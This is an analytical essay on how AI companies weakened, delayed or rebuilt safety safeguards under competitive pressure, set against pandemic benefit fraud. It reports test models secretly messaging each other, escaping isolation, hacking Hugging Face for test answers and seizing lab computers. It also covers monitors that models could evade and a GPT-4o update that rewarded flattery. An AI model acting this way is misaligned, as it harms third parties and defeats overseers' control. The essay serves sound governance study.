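Some tests take longer than any likely release schedule allows. Anthropic (2026) supported an extensive laboratory trial to test whether AI could help people do dangerous biological work. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are already available. An extra month before each release would not solve this. A company would have to hold back a model until the study ended, or accept that the results apply only to the previous model.

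### Late and missing system cards

In 2025 three companies released models without a system card, and only two of them published one later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and published its card about three weeks later. It had called the release experimental and said the card would come when the model became generally available, although members of the public could already use the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 and told the news site TechCrunch that it would not publish a card, because the model was not at the frontier. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on July 9 and published a card about six weeks later.

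The delays can be confirmed from public release dates, without relying on anonymous witnesses. The motives are less certain, because all three companies were releasing models quickly that year but none said it had skipped or postponed a card to beat a rival. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, and an adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. If so, the missing safeguard was disclosure, and nobody outside xAI could check the tests until the card appeared.

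OpenAI's exemption for GPT-4.1 is partly reasonable, since the company already had more capable models. But it lets the company decide which of its models need a system card. The day after it released GPT-4.1, OpenAI promised to continue publishing its findings on dangerous abilities "with each frontier model release". A company can keep a promise like that and publish nothing about a model that millions of people use, if it doesn't classify the model as frontier.

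In 2026 OpenAI promptly published a system card for a much more dangerous model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the model's release to September 3, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) carries the same date. The card includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research. California's reporting law was in force by then, so OpenAI may have published promptly as much because of the law as because its habits had changed. One launch also doesn't show whether other companies became equally prompt.

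### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework in December 2023. Under it, the company rated models from low to critical on several kinds of danger and could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place. In April 2025, OpenAI removed the low and medium levels, which it said had played no practical role. Since then, it may release a model whose dangerous capabilities are rated high if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

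The old limit also applied to the risk left after safeguards, so this is less of a loosening than it sounds. But a lot depends on what counts as sufficient. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on each model, which OpenAI's leaders can reject. A committee of the company's board oversees those decisions.

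The clearest deletion was persuasion, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs. The first version of the framework treated it as one of a model's main dangers, and the second removed it. Goldman and Kahn (2025) put this change in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI now limits the framework to severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it decided that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It handles persuasion instead through its usage policies, which include a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and by investigating influence operations.

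Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI for dropping the category. He points to the old definition of a critical model, one able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could plausibly do damage on the scale OpenAI's definition requires. OpenAI would therefore have had a better case for saying no current model was close to this level, which is a reason to keep the category and report a low score.

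OpenAI gave no competitive reason for dropping persuasion, and a rival's decision suggests that competition did not force the change. Google DeepMind, which was competing with OpenAI, added a similar danger, harmful manipulation, to its own Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, within about five months of OpenAI's decision.

OpenAI's new framework also lets the company lower its requirements for a kind of danger if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that such a release has happened. It must also judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

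OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. It stops OpenAI's safeguards from falling below its rival's, but allows them to fall to just above those of the least careful company. The condition about overall risk may not add much protection. Once a rival has put a dangerous model on sale, a second one could seem to add little risk, and the worse the rival's safeguards are, the easier that is to argue. The requirement to announce the change is probably the strongest condition, because outsiders could then object.

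### A rule for critical models

The 2025 framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of models at the Critical level, which could create a new kind of severe threat, until it has specified the safeguards and security controls they need. OpenAI had not specified these when it published the rule, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

The rule's first real case came on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. The company says it paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, while other work continued, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18 it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI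 confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning.

Whether OpenAI kept its rule depends on how you read the rule. The company wrote stricter requirements and stopped work that fell short of them, and it says it delayed parts of the release. But the framework had set no standard for Critical models in advance, so OpenAI was deciding what was sufficient while a finished or nearly finished product was awaiting release. Leaders of California's unemployment agency had a similar problem in 2020, when they had to decide during the rush which safeguards were essential.

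### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, contained the best-known promise by an AI company to stop if it could not keep its models safe. The original version, quoted by PC Gamer, said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures. The 2024 version described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

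Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allows the company to use a temporary substitute if a model needs the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, and Anthropic cannot provide them immediately. The substitute must give the same assurance, and could include blocking some of the model's answers. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete it. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security measures were in place.

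A footnote still allowed an exception. If a rival passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since its models would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, went much further. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For the most advanced models, the 2025 policy had required security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states. The new policy recommends a similar standard for the whole industry, while Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research and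 closer monitoring of its own development work.

Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. The first three rows of the table summarise an appendix to the policy, and the last follows from what the appendix leaves out. A "highly capable" model is one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
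|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can show strong safety measures | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
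| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

A promise would matter most in the last situation, because that is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The second requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, which will be hard to get unless they all let outsiders inspect them.

Anthropic kept its freedom to pause. In April 2026 it added a statement that it might pause even where the appendix did not require it, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This indicates the company's intentions, but it could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking the policy.

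### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Competition is better documented as a cause of this change than of any other, because the company itself cites it. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In the policy, Anthropic makes the same case against pausing unilaterally that it repeated in June, and adds that a careful developer that paused while others went ahead would lose its ability to do safety research.

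But Anthropic was preparing for this situation in advance, and writes that it "has not yet arisen". The company had applied the ASL-3 safeguards to relevant models in May 2025 without waiting for its rivals, and found the cost reasonable. But it expected later levels to be far harder. It cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which says that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

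Anthropic gives two further reasons. The first is that governments had moved more slowly than it hoped, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The second is that the danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but a company in that situation will struggle to convince rivals and legislators that they must do the same.

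These are serious problems, and it is better for a company to say beforehand that it cannot meet a promise than to break it quietly. Anthropic says it could have defined the later levels to be easy to satisfy, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. However, a company could use Anthropic's argument about careless rivals at every release, because in a close race some competitor will nearly always seem less careful.

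Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some of them conclude that safety promises from AI companies are worthless. He thinks The Wall Street Journal oversimplified when it blamed competitive pressure, but says its account "doesn't seem wrong". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes the greater openness but warns that other companies may treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

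Before Anthropic rewrote its policy, it, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all said publicly that they might do less if other companies did less. The footnote that let Anthropic lower its requirements was already in its October 2024 policy, well before this rewrite. Google DeepMind said in its framework in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. OpenAI added its clause about rivals two months later.

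### Smaller changes near a threshold

Anthropic made some narrower changes just before a safeguard took effect. On May 14, 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to defend against employees with direct access to the systems that run its models and employees working for a foreign state. The earlier version had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders.

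The company said the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by staff, because someone who wanted help with a weapon would be more likely to trick the public version of a model than to steal it. This may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the month it first applied. The company did not mention competitors in its explanation.

The 2025 policy also had a threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, the company decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached it, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy replaced it with the threshold about fitting two years of progress into one.

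Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing its own goals. It had voluntarily published a report on that danger, so the change had little immediate effect. But the company has since revised the new threshold twice. In July 2026 it clarified that the threshold would not apply when overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. Anthropic says the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, which it admits has been difficult to define. The revisions may well be honest attempts to define it, but outsiders cannot rely on a threshold that the company may redefine as its models approach it.

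The July version also narrowed an internal check. In February, Anthropic promised to show all regular staff its full risk reports, and noted that they could object if the public versions omitted too much. It now promises the full text to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited version to the rest. Anthropic says that it has grown and that some of the material is too sensitive to share so widely.

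### How these safeguards were lost

The five kinds of loss found in the benefit programmes also fit these cases, though unevenly.

| Kind of loss | AI cases | Evidence | Was competition the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by law | None of these cases | | |
| Waived by managers | Anthropic's firm promise to pause, OpenAI's persuasion category, cards missing at release | Published policies and release dates | Anthropic says so for its promise; only suspected for the cards; not shown for persuasion |
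| Switched off by mistake | No clear case; the nearest is Anthropic's omission of basic methods from some tests | Anthropic's own review | Not shown |
| Overwhelmed by volume | Time for testing and outside testers' access | Mostly unnamed people | Unnamed people say so for o3 |
| Never built | Standards for the most dangerous models, full monitoring of training | The companies' own documents | Not shown |

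In the last row, for example, OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some of its training runs went unmonitored until mid-2026. In 2023, Anthropic deliberately left its fourth and fifth safety levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it understood the dangers better, but it dropped the system of levels for future models before defining them.

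Shortened testing could also count as a waiver. An AI company chooses how many models to release and when, whereas unemployment agencies did not choose how many people would lose their jobs in April 2020. If the company's testers cannot keep up, its managers can postpone the launch or hire more testers. Outside testers cannot make those choices, so their position is more like that of an overwhelmed agency.

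The companies' documents are also biased evidence of why safeguards changed, because a company has good reason to describe a change as an improvement rather than admit it was afraid of losing customers. Anonymous employees may have grievances and may not know why their managers set a deadline. Anthropic's statement about competition is stronger evidence because it was embarrassing, although blaming rivals also shifts some responsibility away from the company.

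### Safeguards that grew

Over the same period, companies added many safeguards, some of them because of the policies that critics now call weak. Anthropic built filters to meet its ASL-3 standard that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons. Several other companies have since introduced similar filters. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and these policies later helped shape the laws that now require such documents.

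OpenAI's 2025 framework added provisions as well as removing some. It introduced reports on whether a model's safeguards work, whereas earlier reports had concentrated on what the model could do. It listed AI that improves AI as a separate danger. For models with High hacking ability, it required protection against misbehavior by the model itself when OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale.

Protection against misuse also appears to have improved. When OpenAI tested its models with requests meant to trick them into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent and Astra refused 91.5 percent. OpenAI chose the requests and ran the test itself. Astra is also far better at hacking, so each attempt that succeeds could do more damage than before.

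Anthropic's 2026 policy requires a new document, the Risk Report, every three to six months. In it, the company must explain how dangerous it thinks its models are, what it is doing about the danger, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. If the company goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar dangers, it must describe that reasoning and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on the policy. In April 2026 the trust also gained the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

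Anthropic's policy requires it to give an outside reviewer the nearly complete text of a Risk Report when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer has 30 days to comment and may publish criticism, including of Anthropic's conduct during the review. The policy does not require Anthropic to delay a release until the comments arrive. In February 2026 the company said none of its models yet required such a review, though it was running trials.

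Most of these additions run automatically or produce information on a schedule separate from the launch, so they need not delay a release much. The safeguards that shrank were more often ones that took time before a release or could stop it. There are exceptions, such as OpenAI's delay of parts of Astra. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and Europe. OpenAI cannot change those laws, though it can rewrite its own Preparedness Framework whenever it likes.

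## Whether AI safeguards have come back

OpenAI published a system card for Astra promptly, but few of the other safeguards that AI companies shortened or rewrote have returned in their old form. More often, companies have added new protections after a failure. The four degrees of return, from a rule on paper to protection in the next rush, apply to these additions too. What prompted the change also matters, because a company that acts only when a failure becomes public will leave hidden failures uncorrected.

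### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this eagerness to please sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how the update passed the company's review.

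OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new score probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

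The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests of areas such as maths, coding and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no test before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's own experts, who talk to each new model before release, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It launched the update because the trial users had liked it, and later admitted that this was a mistake.

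The user trial was almost bound to miss the problem, because it measured users' approval, which the model had been trained to win. Another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same result, so this failure differs from the rushed testing that people described for o3 in the same month. OpenAI had never built the test it needed, and it overruled the one check that had found a sign of trouble. OpenAI's explanation does not mention competition.

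By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change the model's training and instructions. In the longer explanation, it also promised to change its launch process. It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to its experts' impressions. It would treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements looked good. In some cases it would let volunteers try a model early, and it would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

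Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has kept the most important of these promises, because the public may never hear about a launch that it blocks. The essay *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* says that restoring the old version did not end the harm. It blames GPT-4o for later cases of delusion and suicide, and counts it as the first of three failures in how OpenAI trains its models. By the summer of 2025, Kashmir Hill had reported on people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". Her article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which compares what companies said about sycophancy with what they did.

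Some evidence suggests that OpenAI now withdraws a model because of its behaviour. Mowshowitz quotes an employee who said the company had taken down a "well loved" unreleased system for further testing, which slowed its internal work. OpenAI did this after its own review found problems, rather than in response to a public scandal. However, the system was in use only inside the company, so OpenAI had no launch date to meet and no customers waiting for it. OpenAI also wrote its own 2025 launch rules and can relax them.

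### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, and later gained control of some of OpenAI's own research computers. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of this. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI did not know that its models were responsible until July 20, a day after one of its own security alarms went off.

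OpenAI had turned off some of its protections because a model that refuses to hack, or that a filter keeps interrupting, will look less capable than it is. But the company also ran the test without its monitoring software, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It already used this software on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding models. Monitoring doesn't have to interfere with a test unless it finds something, so the need to measure the models' full ability was not a good reason to leave it out.

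OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring by studying this incident. The monitoring it had in early July might have done worse.

OpenAI had also had early warnings. In late May an internal team saw a model leaving messages for others and getting forbidden access to the internet. The security team began to respond on July 5, after the models had overloaded a shared system. It fixed the flaws it knew about and later rebuilt the system. The people leading the response did not know how much the models had been communicating, and OpenAI resumed the tests. By July 8 the models had found another way to exchange messages.

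OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Sam Altman said that Astra's training stopped for two weeks. He said OpenAI was also slowing down because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they pursued aims their developers had not intended, so the break-in may not explain the whole pause. In late August OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. By mid-November the company was inviting METR to examine its "largest reinforcement learning run to date", so it had resumed very large-scale training, though possibly not the run it had put on hold.

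OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and has access to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. If the monitoring software raises one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI also set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and separated risky work more strictly from the internet.

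OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it monitored every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. By its own account, both the rule and the practice are in place. It is less certain how well the monitoring works. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI was using on July 21, and METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways a model could have avoided it.

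The two organisations also investigated the break-in and published a 91-page report. But OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). That left out the missed warning in May, the start of the security response on July 5 and the takeover of OpenAI's own computers on July 19. OpenAI's technical report covers the longer period, so the public mostly has to rely on the company's own account of these events.

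Harm to another company and the publicity that followed prompted most of these changes. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its stricter controls would slow research. It accepted this slowdown only after the break-in, although its staff had seen the first signs almost two months earlier.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which testers can't learn from the model alone.

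In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman later matched the promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help criminals. Evaluators can examine that information and tell the public what they conclude.

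The terms in this table come from the evaluators' own announcements, Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six staff with desks, company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require some redactions |
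| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training records and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
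| Goodfire at OpenAI | Tools for analysing what happens inside a model | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

METR will also work at OpenAI, looking for misbehaviour in that very large training run and choosing for itself what to investigate within it.

Redactions can keep much of what an evaluator learns out of its public report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The review went ahead despite competition, but competition kept the public from checking the reasons behind METR's conclusions.

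Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote an earlier review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), under stricter terms that let Anthropic block publication altogether, but Anthropic removed nothing. These reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, while the later team had much deeper access and so could have revealed far more secrets. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness. METR's right to say what kinds of evidence are missing is more useful, because it lets readers judge how much they have to take on trust.

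OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

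These limits could matter a great deal. In May 2026, a few OpenAI employees knew that models were leaving each other messages, but the people who later handled the security incident did not understand how serious this was. An evaluator who could read internal messages or talk to staff might have heard about it, while one who saw only selected models and documents would have had to find it in the data.

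OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and Transluce can ask for more access and will publicly report any access OpenAI refused. Transluce will also give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI started the programme voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised.

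Nothing guarantees that evaluators will keep the access they have. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. Gyges also cites METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An auditor who had dated someone at the company would normally have to step aside.

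Gyges is right about authority, but evaluators without any can still find failures that a company has missed, and a company that ended their access after a critical report would attract attention. That attention gives evaluators less protection when a company refuses access before any report exists. On September 9, three days before Amodei called for outside evaluators, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. OpenAI's agreements with American and British government testers are also voluntary, as *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) acknowledges.

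### What governments have done

In June 2026, the US government in effect stopped a model's release for the first time. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, the government barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using it or Mythos, a version that lacked the same safeguards and that Anthropic gave only to trusted organisations. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone.

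Amazon had reportedly found a way to make Fable 5 search for security flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said other public models could help attackers just as much. It then worked with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, and users got Fable 5 back the next day.

In this case, a government order made the safeguard stronger within three weeks. But officials had acted without published standards, so a company could not know in advance what would get its model suspended. Anthropic asked for a shared way to judge how serious such weaknesses are. OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, did not want that kind of process to become the long-term default. Both companies had a commercial interest in fewer delays, but a predictable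 rule would also help the public by making it harder for officials to single out a company or exempt one.

A government check before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks later. OpenAI was testing the model mainly responsible on its own computers and never planned to release it.

California has had a disclosure law for the largest developers since January 2026, but its strongest response to the break-in has been a lawsuit. On November 16 the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). OpenAI announced its four evaluators the same day, but the suit can't have prompted that programme because Transluce had published its agreement three days earlier. Unlike an embedded evaluator,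 a court could eventually order OpenAI to hand over internal documents, including those about the missed warnings.

The European Union has broader powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that models had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such tests outside the law. If they are right, the EU cannot act against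 a model that is still in the laboratory, even if it is more dangerous than those on the market.

But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing other duties under the same Act, those for high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants.

### Proposals to make safeguards last

A law could require every company to test a new model for a minimum period before release. No company could then get ahead by testing for less time, and outside testers would have more than a few days. But OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. A four-week minimum would have meant a total of 20 weeks of waiting, including for updates that fixed problems. Lawmakers could exempt small updates, but OpenAI had expected the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic to be subtle, and later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Extra weeks also help only if testers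 look for the right problem, and nobody at OpenAI was testing for sycophancy.

A minimum period before release would also not cover models that stay inside the company. Testing during training would, and it might catch bad behaviour before further training reinforces it. But the model keeps changing during training, so results can go out of date and evaluators would have to repeat their tests. They would also need to see some of a company's most valuable secrets. The tests themselves can be dangerous too, as OpenAI discovered. Lawrence Chan told Axios that earlier tests, stronger isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a box that can hold something much smarter than its builders.

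The third proposal is to guarantee evaluators access by law, so that they could criticise a company without fear of losing that access. Companies could reasonably object that each new person with access might leak secrets or become a target for spies. Few organisations have the necessary skills, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If any group could demand access, some would be unqualified, but if companies chose the groups, they could avoid their toughest critics. A government agency could approve evaluators instead, and check them for the social and financial ties that worry Gyges. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says access isn't enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

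Evaluators who are free to publish still need rules about timing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators make them public. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but for other findings it could let a company launch a model before customers learn what was wrong with it. Either a fixed limit on the delay or a ban on releasing the model in the meantime would solve most of this problem.

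None of the embedded evaluators can stop a training run or a launch. Giving them that power would be risky because they can be wrong and would not suffer the consequences of a mistaken delay. A narrower option would be to make OpenAI's 30-minute rule a legal requirement for every company, and to have someone outside the company approve the restart after a severe alert. A company that paused would still lose time to its rivals, but its managers would not have to decide under competitive pressure whether the warning was serious enough to justify stopping.

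## How far the lesson from benefit fraud carries over to AI

The history of the benefit programmes suggests a prediction about AI companies. It rests on four premises:

1. Under pressure, institutions first lose the checks that cost time now and prevent harm nobody sees.
2. The loss of these checks causes much of the harm that follows.
3. The checks return only after visible harm, when most of the exposure (the money or people at risk) is past.
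4. AI companies face pressure with the same features.

The four premises are each partly right, but not right enough to show that AI companies will lose their safeguards in the same order as the benefit agencies did and restore them too late.

### Which checks go first

Some checks disappeared because of laws or mistakes, not because a manager wanted to save time. Congress barred the SBA from requiring tax returns for EIDL loans, and California's unemployment agency, EDD, paid unverified claims because its leaders misunderstood their own software. If laws and mistakes explain why checks disappeared, the time a check takes may not predict whether an institution will lose it.

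But both examples resulted from haste. EDD's leaders were looking for barriers to remove when they waived the stop-payment alerts, and Congress wanted aid to reach people within weeks.

The SBA's failure to use Do Not Pay is harder to explain, because the search would have delayed few applicants. AI companies have also given up safeguards that were not yet slowing them down. Anthropic dropped its firm promise to pause before it ever had to choose between pausing and falling behind a careless rival. Institutions therefore also abandon checks that they only expect to slow them down, and they overlook some that would cause little delay.

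There is little evidence about which safeguards go first under pressure. The main losses of safeguards in the benefit programmes came within a few weeks in March and April 2020, too close together to show an order. It is easier to see which safeguards survived. The SBA's automatic credit screening kept running through millions of applications, and AI companies have added filters and automated tests while outside testers report shorter deadlines. In both fields, the safeguards most at risk seem to be those that need experts' time before a payment or a launch. Even these can survive, as the FDA showed by insisting on large vaccine trials.

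### Whether lost checks cause the harm

Benefit agencies in 2020 faced about ten times the usual number of claims and had to launch a new programme, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA). They would have paid many false claims even with every check in place. But fraud was far more common in PUA than in regular claims at the same overloaded agencies, so volume can't be the whole explanation. GAO believes that a legal duty to check applicants before paying them would have prevented much of the pandemic fraud or exposed it sooner. It doesn't say how much would have been prevented and how much only exposed sooner. The difference matters because agencies recovered so little of the money they had already paid out.

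The break-in at Hugging Face also had more than one cause. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the company's models were running with reduced safeguards so that it could fully test their hacking ability, and that they got around the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Better monitoring might have stopped the models sooner, but the lack of it did not cause them to misbehave.

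Benefit auditors could compare fraud rates in two programmes run by the same agencies. AI researchers have only a handful of known incidents, and most of the facts about them come from the companies responsible. Missing checks plausibly made some of these incidents worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Whether the checks return too late

Some of the checks on benefit claims returned within months. AI companies release new models often, and can learn from each one before releasing the next. OpenAI wants governments to make policy in a similar way, by "establishing consensus safeguards today, learning from experience", and strengthening the rules as models improve.

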